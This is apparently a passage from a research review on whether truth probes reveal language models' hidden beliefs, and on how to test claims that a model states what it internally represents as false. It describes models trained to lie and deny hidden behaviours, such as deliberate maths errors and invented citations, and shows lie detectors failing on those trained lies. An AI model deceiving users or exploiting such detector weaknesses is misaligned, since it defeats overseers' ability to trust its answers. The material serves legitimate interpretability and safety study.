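Seo and colleagues then made the shortcuts less useful by testing on topics absent from the training data. For Mintaka, they also removed the yes-or-no and numerical questions. The table compares the text-only classifier with a probe, a small neural network that took Llama's activations as input. The questions in the Explain dataset require long descriptive answers, while those in ParaRel and Mintaka require short ones.

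| Dataset | Test questions | Text only (AUROC) | Probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | original | 0.826 | 0.888 |
| ParaRel | new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| Mintaka | original | 0.667 | 0.771 |
| Mintaka | new topics, fewer types | 0.616 | 0.728 |
| Explain | original | 0.694 | 0.847 |
| Explain | new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 |

The probe did better than the text-only classifier in every row, so the activations added some information beyond the text. Its lead was only about 6 points on the original ParaRel questions. On new topics the lead grew to 13 points, because the text-only classifier's score fell more than the probe's. On Explain, the lead shrank from 15 points to 7.

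Seo and colleagues treat this lead as an estimate of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. The estimate is probably too high. An 8-billion-parameter model can extract more from a question's wording than a small encoder can, so part of the lead may still come from the wording.

#### Readings taken before the answer exists

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the activation at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. They trained probes on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a text-only classifier on an OpenAI model's embeddings of the same questions.

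On unseen trivia questions, the text-only classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. But on questions about birth years, city locations and simple sums, the probe did better for all six. Its advantage on new material suggests that it had learned something about the model's own state, while the text-only classifier had relied more on cues specific to trivia. On mathematical word problems, neither scored much above 0.6.

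A low reading taken before the model answers cannot be a judgement that its answer is false. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the probe's direction may represent confidence. When models replied "I don't know", the readings tended to be even lower than for wrong answers. A probe that reads the end of an answer could pick up confidence too.

Two of Mistral 7B's answers show how a researcher could go wrong by mistaking this signal for a truth judgement. The model correctly gave 1948 as the birth year of the actor Jim Carter, but the reading was among the lowest for correct answers about birth years. For the writer A. A. Milne, it gave 1892 instead of 1882, and the reading was among the highest for wrong answers. The researcher would conclude that the model secretly rejected the correct year for Carter and sincerely believed the wrong year for Milne.

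#### Questions about recent events

The date of an event is another cue. A model usually has little information about events after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If a test combines easy questions about earlier events with questions about later ones, "correct" and "before the cutoff" become almost the same label. A probe could then score well by detecting whether a question mentions a recent year.

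*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* breaks this link by adding obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62 per cent of the well-known questions correctly, 33 per cent of the obscure ones and 20 per cent of those about events after the cutoff. The study compared its probe with four predictors that had no access to activations. The simplest used only the words of the question. The one given the most information also used the question's subject area and how hard the author expected the question to be.

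The probe beat the best of these predictors by 2.4 percentage points on all the questions and by 3.0 points on those from before the cutoff. On the obscure questions alone, it did 2.5 points worse. All three differences were within experimental noise, so for this model and these questions, the researcher learned almost nothing about correctness from the activations beyond what was available from the text.

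On balanced samples from two other question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best text-only predictor by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Llama refused many questions, and refusals counted as incorrect, but its probe still led by 20.8 and 17.7 points when they were excluded. Model size doesn't explain the difference either, since the probe for Qwen3-4B, which is larger than the Llama model, led by only 5.8 points on PopQA. The study suggests that Llama's later training may be responsible, because it included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong. A small Qwen model graded all the answers, and no human checked its grades for Llama.

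Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that text-only predictors explain much, but usually not all, of what probes predict. On the competition problems, the predictions of their linear probes had a rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' success rates. A predictor based on the words in each problem reached 0.25 to 0.47, and one based on the problem's length reached at most 0.30. On programming tasks, the word-based predictor was slightly better than the probe at predicting one DeepSeek model's success, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.81.

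### Wrong answers that look wrong

When a probe reads activations from a finished answer, the answer's form may reveal whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues avoided this in their experiments on logic problems by allowing only YES or NO answers. They chose that design after testing what happens when models write the conclusions themselves.

They compared probes with a predictor that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. The figures are AUROCs on material left out of training, and the last two rows are for a 4-billion-parameter model:

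| How researchers decided which answers were correct | Ten visible features | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword overlap | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Strict judgement by other language models | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Lenient judgement by other language models | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Adding the probe's information to the visible features did not improve the predictions. The models often failed by writing a fragment or half a conclusion, so a reader could spot many of the errors without checking the logic. A probe that had learned to detect incomplete answers would contradict a model that gave a short but correct answer.

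Villuri and colleagues also tested probes on activations recorded before the model answered. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat all of these probes. The researchers argue that this kind of experiment can't show that the activations contain a judgement about the answer, because the probes' success has a simpler explanation. They don't conclude that the activations contain no such judgement.

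#### Labels that create a signal

Labelling answers by keyword overlap can make a probe more likely to rely on cues in the text. This method counts an answer as correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "The module passes its tests and can be released". The answer "The module passes its tests and can't be released" is wrong but shares nearly all of these words, while "It is ready to ship" is correct but shares almost none. A probe trained on such labels would learn to detect the wording of an answer, and its success would look like evidence of an internal judgement.

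When Villuri and colleagues replaced keyword labels with strict judgements by language models, the share of answers counted as correct fell from 15.7 to 5.5 per cent, so most of the answers that the keywords had marked correct failed the stricter test. Testing the probe on new problems did not reveal the faulty labels because the researchers had used the same keyword rule to label those problems.

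Incomplete reference answers cause similar errors. The ParaRel dataset includes a question about what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and lists only "physics" as correct, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. As Seo and colleagues point out, a probe trained on such labels can learn that answers to questions about fields of work are usually "wrong". If the model then answers "mathematics" and the probe classifies this as false, a researcher who checks the dataset will see the probe as apparently right and the model as wrong, which is the pattern expected of hidden knowledge.

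### Conclusions that sound plausible

Restricting the model to YES or NO removes clues from its answer, but the statement it judges can still contain some. To measure this on their logic problems, Villuri and colleagues trained one probe on activations from the complete problems, one on activations from the problems without their premises, and one on activations from the problems with premises taken from other problems. Without the right premises, a model can't work out whether a conclusion follows, so the second and third probes should have scored close to 0.5 if a conclusion's plausibility were unrelated to whether it followed.

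The probe for complete problems had an AUROC of 0.962, but the other two reached 0.817 and 0.828. The clues were strongest in conclusions made false by negation. On these conclusions, the probe without premises reached 0.933, perhaps because a negated sentence often sounds odd by itself. If a probe relied on such clues, its reading would contradict the model's stated answer when the model correctly rejected a plausible conclusion.

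The AUROC of the probe without premises fell to 0.592 when the false conclusion used the same words in different roles, as when "the dog chased the cat" becomes "the cat chased the dog". The probe for complete problems scored 0.915. Only 46 false conclusions were of this kind, but the large gap suggests that the activations also reflected whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

The task with the ant on a grid removed these clues. Each false final position was the true end of another path with the same number of moves, so true and false positions looked alike. A probe given only the stated position scored exactly 0.500, so the plausibility of that position can't explain why the main probe beat the logit margin on short paths.

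## Information the model carries but does not use

Suppose a probe works on new datasets and negated sentences, stays accurate when likelihood or instructions could skew its readings, and outperforms predictors that use only the text. Its readings are then good evidence of what the activations contain. To call them the model's beliefs, a researcher must also assume that the model uses the information the probe reads.

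### Verdicts that belong to the probe

Marks and Tegmark's datasets include statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Suppose that one coordinate of the activation holds the first number and another holds the second, and that the model never compares them. A linear probe with weights of 1 and −1 would subtract the second from the first:

| Statement | Activation | Probe's score | Probe's verdict |
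|---|---|---|---|
| 61 is larger than 74 | (61, 74) | −13 | false |
| 81 is larger than 54 | (81, 54) | 27 | true |

This probe would be right about every pair of numbers, but the comparison happens in the probe. The model supplies only the parts.

A model may also compute a verdict that has no effect on what it writes. Later layers don't necessarily use everything that earlier layers put in the activation. A probe can't distinguish an unused verdict from one that affects the answer, because it measures only the activation, not what later layers do with it.

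In Levinstein and Herrmann's example, a forecaster makes his predictions by reversing his uncle's share tips. Suppose the uncle is wrong about 90 shares in 100. The forecaster is then right about those 90, and he contradicts his uncle on all 100. The uncle believes his own tips and buys shares based on them, and the reversed forecasts play no part in what he does. Anyone who treated the forecasts as a reading of the uncle's mind would wrongly conclude that he secretly knows which shares will fall and lies about nearly all of them.

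### What a representation needs

Levinstein and Herrmann diagnose the mistake with three conditions from Harding (2023), who proposed them for deciding when a pattern of activations represents a property:

- *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the pattern could, in principle, be wrong about the property.

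The reversed forecasts carry information about share prices but fail the condition of use. The possibility of misrepresentation matters because beliefs can be false. If a model has absorbed a myth, its internal mark for "true" should appear on the myth as well as on facts. Training a probe on correct labels makes this mark harder to find, because it penalises the probe for following the mark when the mark is wrong.

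Philosophers disagree about whether this condition belongs on the list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain a system's successes and failures.

In a later paper, the same two philosophers set out standards specifically for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

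| Standard | What it requires | Can probe readings alone test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | yes, with labels |
| Coherence | Readings are logically consistent, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and survive rephrasing | yes, even without labels |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects | yes |
| Use | The model draws on the representation, in the way it would draw on a belief, to decide what to output | no |

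They regard misrepresentation as redundant here, because anything that represents truth values could assign the wrong one. Uniformity is partly for the researcher's convenience. A model could track truth differently for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but a probe would have no single representation to find.

A probe can do well on the first three standards and still resemble the forecaster example, since the reversed tips could also be accurate, consistent with one another, and equally good for banks and airlines.

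It is harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses grammatical information. If a researcher edits a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". A belief has no such fixed effect on what the model writes. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but the two would write different things.

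One proposed test looks at decisions that depend on the belief. In an imagined example, a researcher asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a walk in the rain, and pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation.

### Training the same probe on random labels

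Before testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds, a researcher can check how much of the probe's success comes from its own capacity to learn. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 possible tags at random. For example, "dog" might be tagged as a verb wherever it appeared. ELMo's training could not have taught it these tags, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

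*Selectivity* is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. These are the figures in per cent:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the large network did almost as well on arbitrary labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 0.6 points less accurate than one on the first, but 5.4 points more selective.

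*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to AUROC, for probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will correct its answer. Transplanting earlier activations works more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

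The choice of random labels is open to criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either. The ideal probe for such a task would only memorise, so the test measures something narrower than the ability to learn a linguistic task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a misleading ranking, in which its prompt-based probe appeared the least selective because it got 74.48 per cent of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Another test in the same study suggested the opposite.

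A more serious limitation for truth probes is that high selectivity doesn't show which property the probe detects or whether the model uses it. If researchers gave each pair of numbers a random label, the probe that subtracts one number from the other would be right about half the time. Its selectivity would be close to 50 points, which is excellent, although the model in that example never compares the numbers. A probe that detects common belief rather than truth would pass just as easily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property, but it is only a sign that the probe didn't just memorise its labels. A control task can't test whether the model uses the information, because it changes nothing inside the model.

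### Changing the activations

A causal test alters the model's activations and checks whether its answers change:

1. Train a probe and scale its direction to length 1, giving ŵ.
2. Choose a layer and a token position.
3. Run the model on a statement and alter the activation h there before later layers read it. To shift it, replace h with h + αŵ, where α sets the size of the push. To erase the direction, replace h with h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.
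4. Let the remaining layers run, and record the answer.
5. Repeat with a random direction, to see how much any disturbance of that size would change.

For example, if h is (3, 4) and ŵ is (1, 0), a shift with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and erasure gives (0, 4). If these edits change the model's answers much more than the same edits along random directions do, later layers are probably sensitive to something along ŵ.

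#### Marks and Tegmark's interventions

Marks and Tegmark first tested where to intervene. They replaced the model's activations on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, one at a time, with those from the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. Swaps at the end of the statement were among those that moved the model's answer towards "TRUE", so Marks and Tegmark applied their shifts there.

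Each shift was just large enough to move the probe's reading from its average for false statements to its average for true ones. The effect was measured by the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Suppose this difference is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and a shift raises it to 0.56 for false ones. That is a rise of 1.36, or 85 per cent of the 1.6 gap between false and true statements.

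They compared two ways of finding a direction, both using sentences about cities and their negations. One was logistic regression, the standard training method for a linear probe. The other simply subtracted the average activation of false statements from that of true ones. The table gives the percentage of the way that answers moved on statements about Spanish words:

| Model | Direction | From false to true | From true to false |
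|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | logistic regression | 33 | 52 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | difference of averages | 85 | 97 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | logistic regression | 61 | 100 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | difference of averages | 81 | 95 |

The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but on the smaller model, the logistic regression direction moved false statements less than half as far as the other probe's direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from features that overlap with truth, which improves classification but turns the direction away from the one the model uses.

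These effects were large, and they occurred on a different subject from the training data. They are the best evidence from that period that models use something close to truth when they judge simple statements, although the likelihood direction from the same study also changed the answers substantially.

#### More recent tests

Later results are weaker. Ying and colleagues tested their general and specific truth directions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. For each, they compared the log probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Shifting the model's activations along the specific directions increased the difference by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5 per cent. Shifting them along the general direction reduced it by 0.07.

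The effects were smallest where the model had preferred the wrong answer, so the shifts mostly adjusted its confidence in answers it already got right. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, which is useful for monitoring a model but which the model itself does not use. The choice of test may also explain the results, since the general direction was partly trained on sycophancy and the questions were purely factual.

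*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines a case closer to concealment. A linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, yet one reward-trained model never answered truthfully in trials that involved a rival. Shifting its activations along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at each strength tested. Because the rate of truthful answers was already zero, the experiment could have detected an increase but not a decrease.

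Tests on other properties show that a probe can read information the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many separate features, to compare the features a probe relies on with those that affect the model's output. Removing features that mattered to both changed the model's output far more often than removing the same number of random features. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

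*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) finds that a model's use of information can also be a matter of degree. It tests models that name the emotion in a recorded voice by replacing parts of their activations with parts from another recording. Replacing the part used directly to compute the answer scores changed 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points more answers than a random replacement did. For emotion information outside that part, the difference was never more than 2.1 points. In one model examined more closely, this outside information shifted the answer scores towards the other recording's emotion, but rarely enough to change the answer.

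Weak probes may explain some of the disappointing results. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports three attempts to stop models from giving in and changing their answers. Erasing directions whose probes scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, while erasing one that scored 0.778 reduced the changes by 4.8 percentage points. The direction at 0.632 was statistically significant, so it carried information about whether the model would give in. Three models are too few to establish how high a probe must score for erasure to work.

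### When the answers change for another reason

A successful intervention shows that the model responds to the altered activation, but not that the same mechanism operates without the intervention. Makelov and colleagues (2024), as summarised in Jiang's *Refit the Probe* (2026), found that an intervention can produce the expected change by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on all ordinary text, but if it ever rose, later layers would favour "TRUE". The model's usual answers depend on something else entirely. A probe with weights (1, 1) classifies every statement correctly, because the second coordinate contributes nothing:

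| | Activation | Probe's score | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | (−1, 0) | −1 | none |
| After a shift of (2, 2) | (1, 2) | 3 | towards "TRUE" |

The shift changes the answer only through the second coordinate, which it moves to a value that never occurs in normal use. Because the shift also changes the reading, the result looks the same as if the model had used the truth signal in the first coordinate.

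Any large shift carries a similar risk because it can push activations outside the range the later layers were trained on. A small shift avoids this but may be too weak to have an effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* used shifts of at most 8.6 per cent of the activation's typical length in its main sweep, so the null result there could be due to the small shifts as much as to the model not using the information.

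Erasure experiments can also be misleading. Jiang trained small models to track how deeply brackets were nested. Deleting one probe direction from a Transformer reduced its accuracy on the task by nearly a third, yet a new probe could read the depth perfectly from what remained. Because the information was still there, the drop in accuracy didn't show that the model needed it. When Jiang deleted 100 of the 128 directions at random, the same kind of model lost 59 per cent of its accuracy above chance.

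### When nothing changes

Jiang uses a two-coordinate example to explain why a model may still use a value when erasing what the probe reads doesn't change the model's answers. Suppose the model stores the value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Erasing that copy leaves (0, y). If later layers read the second copy, the answers stay the same, even though the model depends completely on y.

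In Jiang's experiments, erasing a single direction reduced performance by at most 4.9 per cent on two tasks that require keeping a running result, such as whether a string has contained an odd number of ones. Jiang then repeatedly trained a probe, erased its direction and trained another on what was left, until no probe beat chance or 100 directions had been erased. Erasing all of those directions eliminated between 78 and 98 per cent of the models' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Erasing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 3.9 per cent.

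In one run, a new probe performed at chance after repeated erasure, but the model still solved the task. We would expect this result if the model did not use the information, though the information might have survived in a form that no linear probe can detect. Most of these models were tiny, and all the tasks were artificial. But information about truth also seems to exist in several copies. After Ying and colleagues removed four general truth directions, new probes still separated true statements from false ones within each domain.

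Sometimes steering leaves a model's answers unchanged because the method has failed. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) included a check in which steering should have pushed the model towards a different answer, but it changed none of 400 answers. The researchers had decided in advance how to interpret this result, and drew no conclusion about whether the model used the information.

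A researcher may also overlook a representation the model uses by testing for the wrong change in its answers. If a model systematically states the opposite of what it represents, pushing its representation from true to false should move its answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE". A researcher who counted only moves towards "FALSE" would miss this, even though the model uses the representation every time it answers. When questions have only two possible answers, a model can't always be wrong without using information about the right answer.

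### Whether knowledge requires use

Some researchers don't require that a model use the information it carries. Ying and colleagues define a truth direction by what it encodes, and leave open whether its causal role should matter. Gekhman and colleagues likewise define hidden knowledge by how well an internal score ranks answers.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes philosophical theories on which representing something means carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. On these theories, a successful probe is directly relevant to what a model represents. But some versions need to be loosened before they can cover belief. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, nothing can carry the information that p unless p is true, which would rule out false representations.

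A probe reading is stronger evidence of belief when the probe transfers well. If one simple rule extracts correct answers on many unrelated subjects, the model's activations are organised around something close to truth, and it would be odd if training had produced this for no purpose. It is also hard to show in practice that a model uses the information, because causal tests can easily find use where there is none or miss it where it exists.

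Herrmann and Levinstein hold that a belief must help guide what its holder does, and that a representation can't explain the model's success if it never affects the output. An uncle who gives share tips is a difficult case for anyone who disagrees. His tips carry excellent information about share prices, and a single rule extracts it for every industry, but it would be strange to say that he knows which shares will rise.

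Whether it matters that a model uses the information a probe finds depends on why someone wants to attribute knowledge to the model. A developer who wants better answers can take them from the probe either way. But to claim a divergence is to claim that the model represents one thing as true and states another. If the probe computes the answer itself, or reads information that later layers ignore, the model may contain nothing that conflicts with its stated answer.

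Even so, a model need not use a belief in every answer, just as a person who knows the capital of Peru doesn't use that knowledge when doing sums. *Representation in large language models* objects to Harding's conditions partly because they tie representation to a particular task, which makes explanations less general. A model might rely on the location of Paris when it plans a journey but not when it answers a quiz. A null result on the quiz would then show only that the quiz answer didn't depend on that information.

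## Controls that a claim of divergence needs

No single control is enough to show that a model states one thing and represents another. A probe that passes a negation test may still track common belief, and a causal test on one kind of answer can miss a belief that the model uses elsewhere. A researcher needs several controls, starting with those that take the least work, which can remove most of the disagreements between probe and answer before the more demanding tests begin.

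### The procedure in order

| Step | What the researcher does | Rival explanation it removes | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixes the claim, the items and all cut-offs in advance | The gap appears only under settings chosen afterwards | What a probe reads, what a model states, and how the two are compared |
| 2 | Refits the output threshold | The model favours one answer word | How the answer format can hide a correct judgement |
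| 3 | Asks again in other neutral wordings | The answer depends on phrasing or format | How the answer format can hide a correct judgement |
| 4 | Keeps items on which both readings are confident | One of the readings is close to a guess | Disagreement produced by error and uncertainty |
| 5 | Tests the probe on negations, paraphrases and a new dataset | The probe learned something that fits only its training data | Probes that fail on datasets, prompts and contexts they were not trained on; Negated sentences; Features that accompany truth in the training data |
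| 6 | Compares the probe with text-only baselines | The probe reads cues in the wording | Item difficulty and cues in the text |
| 7 | Matches the items with a comparison set of equal difficulty | Hard items produce more errors | Item difficulty and cues in the text |
| 8 | Tests causal use | The model ignores what the probe reads | Information the model carries but does not use |
| 9 | Compares what remains with the disagreement expected from error | The gap is no larger than two imperfect readings would produce | Disagreement produced by error and uncertainty |

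Steps 2, 3, 4 and 6 remove individual items, while steps 5 and 8 test the probe, so failing either of those two casts doubt on every disagreement.

When stating the claim in step 1, the researcher should specify the expected direction of the gap, the layer the probe will read and how they will obtain the stated answer. Otherwise they can try many layers and report the one with the most striking gap. Villuri and colleagues avoided this on their logic problems by choosing the layer without looking at the proof structure they were about to test. They also treated each proof structure as a unit when they estimated uncertainty, because problems with the same structure tend to have the same outcome. Similarly, 20 surviving disagreements about variants of one statement are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20.

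When the suspected motive for answering falsely is in the prompt, the new wordings in step 3 must keep it. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiple-choice question about cracking passwords quickly. The model chose the answer marked as correct when the prompt was neutral, but chose a different one when the user wanted to get into a boss's email account. A researcher who discarded every answer that changed with the wording would discard this possible lie.

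In step 6, the text-only predictor must be too weak to determine the facts. Otherwise, it could match the probe even when the probe is reading a genuine hidden belief. On the logic problems, Villuri and colleagues used a measure of word overlap, which reached an AUROC of 0.759, and a general-purpose text encoder, which reached 0.642. Both scored well below the probe's 0.964.

### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher suspects that a company's model plays down defects in the company's products. The researcher decides in advance to test the claim that the model denies defects that it represents as real. The researcher collects 1,000 true-or-false statements about the products, and the probe and the stated answer disagree on 180 of them.

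| Step | Disagreements removed | Disagreements left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 180 |
| Refit the output threshold | 90 | 90 |
| Ask again in other neutral wordings | 25 | 65 |
| Keep only confident readings | 30 | 35 |
| Compare with a text-only baseline | 15 | 20 |

The researcher fits the new threshold on statements about other companies' products. Fitting it on the company's own products could hide a real divergence, because a model that denied every defect would look like one that merely favours NO. The new threshold also creates some disagreements, but the researcher ignores these because the model never gave the answers that the threshold assigns to it.

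The rewordings can stay neutral because they don't change the subject matter, which is the suspected motive. In the last row, the text-only predictor removes an item only if it confidently gives the same verdict as the probe, because a predictor that guessed at random would agree with the probe on about half the items.

Error alone could still produce all 20 disagreements. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 statements meet the same conditions as these 20, whether or not the two readings disagree on them. If the probe is wrong on 2 per cent of those 600 and the stated answer on 1.5 per cent, independent errors would produce about 21 disagreements. If both error rates are 0.3 per cent, independent errors would produce about 4 disagreements.

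The researcher can avoid assuming independence by running the whole procedure on 1,000 statements about other companies' products, matched on difficulty. If about 18 disagreements remain there too, the original 20 are not evidence of anything special about the company's products. If only 4 remain, the original set has about 16 more disagreements than the comparison set.

The direction of the gaps also helps rule out random error. If errors were equally likely in either direction, the 20 gaps would split roughly evenly between denied defects and invented ones, and 18 or more would be denied defects in only about one audit in 5,000. However, a probe whose threshold had shifted on this subject could also produce a lopsided split, so the researcher should check the threshold on labelled statements about the same products.

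Suppose the audit finds an excess of 16, the probe passes step 5, and shifting activations along the probe's direction changes the answers far more than random shifts do. This would be good evidence that the model carries and uses information about defects, and that some of its answers contradict that information. It would not identify which answers those are. If error accounts for 4 of the 20, each of them has only about an 80 per cent chance of being a real divergence.

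The result also would not explain the gap. The company might have trained the model to deny defects, or the model might have learned to do so from advertising copy, without tending to mislead anyone on other subjects. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher would need evidence about the model's training or about how it behaves when its answers have consequences.

### Cases where the belief is already known

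The hardest control is to try the probe on a model that is known, from other evidence, to believe the opposite of what it states. If the probe can't find the belief there, its reading of an unknown case is worth little. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have enough such cases. The three authors work at Google DeepMind and are mainly concerned with strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three reasons why an apparent example might not be one:

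- *The behaviour may be a reflex.* A dog that whines at the door may make its owner think it needs the toilet, when it has only learned that whining gets it into the garden. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned a response to the name, with no aim of misleading her.
- *The model may be playing a role.* One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with descriptions of its posture and its steady voice, as if writing fiction. When asked who had probably written prompts of this kind, it often named AI safety researchers.
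- *The prompt may change the belief.* When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make Gemini give up the claim. With prompts like the secret service one, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always worked. In the Qwen case, the model's statement may match what it currently represents.

These difficulties also affect research on lying in the broader sense of saying something one believes to be false. Smith and colleagues point out that a reflex, a role or a changed belief can produce a false statement without a conflicting belief.

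#### Models trained to lie

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to build better cases at the UK's AI Security Institute using *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to behave badly in order to study the behaviour. They first surveyed seven families of existing organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it or simply learned the sentence.

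They then trained 13 organisms of their own, using seven hidden behaviours and two base models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They dropped one combination because it didn't lie consistently enough. One organism makes deliberate mistakes in mathematics when the question is in English, for example, and another invents academic citations on AI safety. The training had five stages:

1. Write a prompt that describes the hidden behaviour and tells the model to deny it.
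2. Have another model write about 2,000 questions, some meant to bring out the behaviour and others to mark its limits, and add some ordinary trivia.
3. Record the base model's reasoning and answers to these questions under the prompt.
4. Have a third model make small corrections to the recordings.
5. Remove the prompt and train the base model on the corrected recordings.

The resulting models write out their reasoning before they answer. Cooney and colleagues kept only responses in which that reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They then looked for signs of the belief in tasks unlike the training questions. One model, trained to believe that every user is female, translated "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French with "je suis allée", which has the feminine ending. When asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender.

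On such indirect tasks, the gender organisms acted on the trained belief in 60 per cent of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78 per cent for Qwen 3.6. Some tasks allow a reasonable answer that ignores gender, so 100 per cent was unlikely. An older organism, trained to believe the user was female, assumed the user was male 23 per cent of the time.

#### Four lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

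- a *reasoning judge*, in which another language model reads the written reasoning and the answer;
- the *Apollo probe*, which averages its score over the words of the answer;
- the *Did-You-Lie probe*, which asks the model whether it lied and reads the activation at its yes or no;
- an *unrelated-questions classifier*, which asks 50 irrelevant yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in the output scores.

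They first tested all four detectors on 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using prompts that instructed or pressured the models to lie. The test questions were trivia that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The judge did especially well on reasoning models, scoring 0.98 on several of the largest, but it scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on some older models.

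The improvement did not carry over to trained lies. The table gives medians for the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
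| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The exact size of each drop is uncertain. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.93 and 0.88 on the two base models, above the median of 0.81.

The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies, so the Apollo probe's near-chance accuracy partly reflects a badly placed cut-off. Cooney and colleagues set each cut-off so that the detector flagged 1 per cent of ordinary replies. Cut-offs set this way are fragile. When they corrected an apparent error in the code released with the original Apollo probe, the share of lies the probe caught in a role-playing test fell from 96 to 73 per cent.

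To find out whether training or the type of lie had caused the drop, they gave the base model the gender prompt without training it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that it failed on the trained models because of the training. The Apollo probe scored 0.50, so it could not detect this type of lie whether the model was trained or only prompted to tell it.

These results count against a confident answer either way. An AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance, so the activations seem to contain some information about the contradiction. But the probes were least reliable in the cases with the best evidence of a conflicting belief, so agreement between such a probe and the model's answer is weak evidence that the answer is honest.

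The 13 organisms are also limited, because both base models come from the same family and every organism learned by imitating a prompted model. A model that began to lie for some other reason might represent its lies differently.

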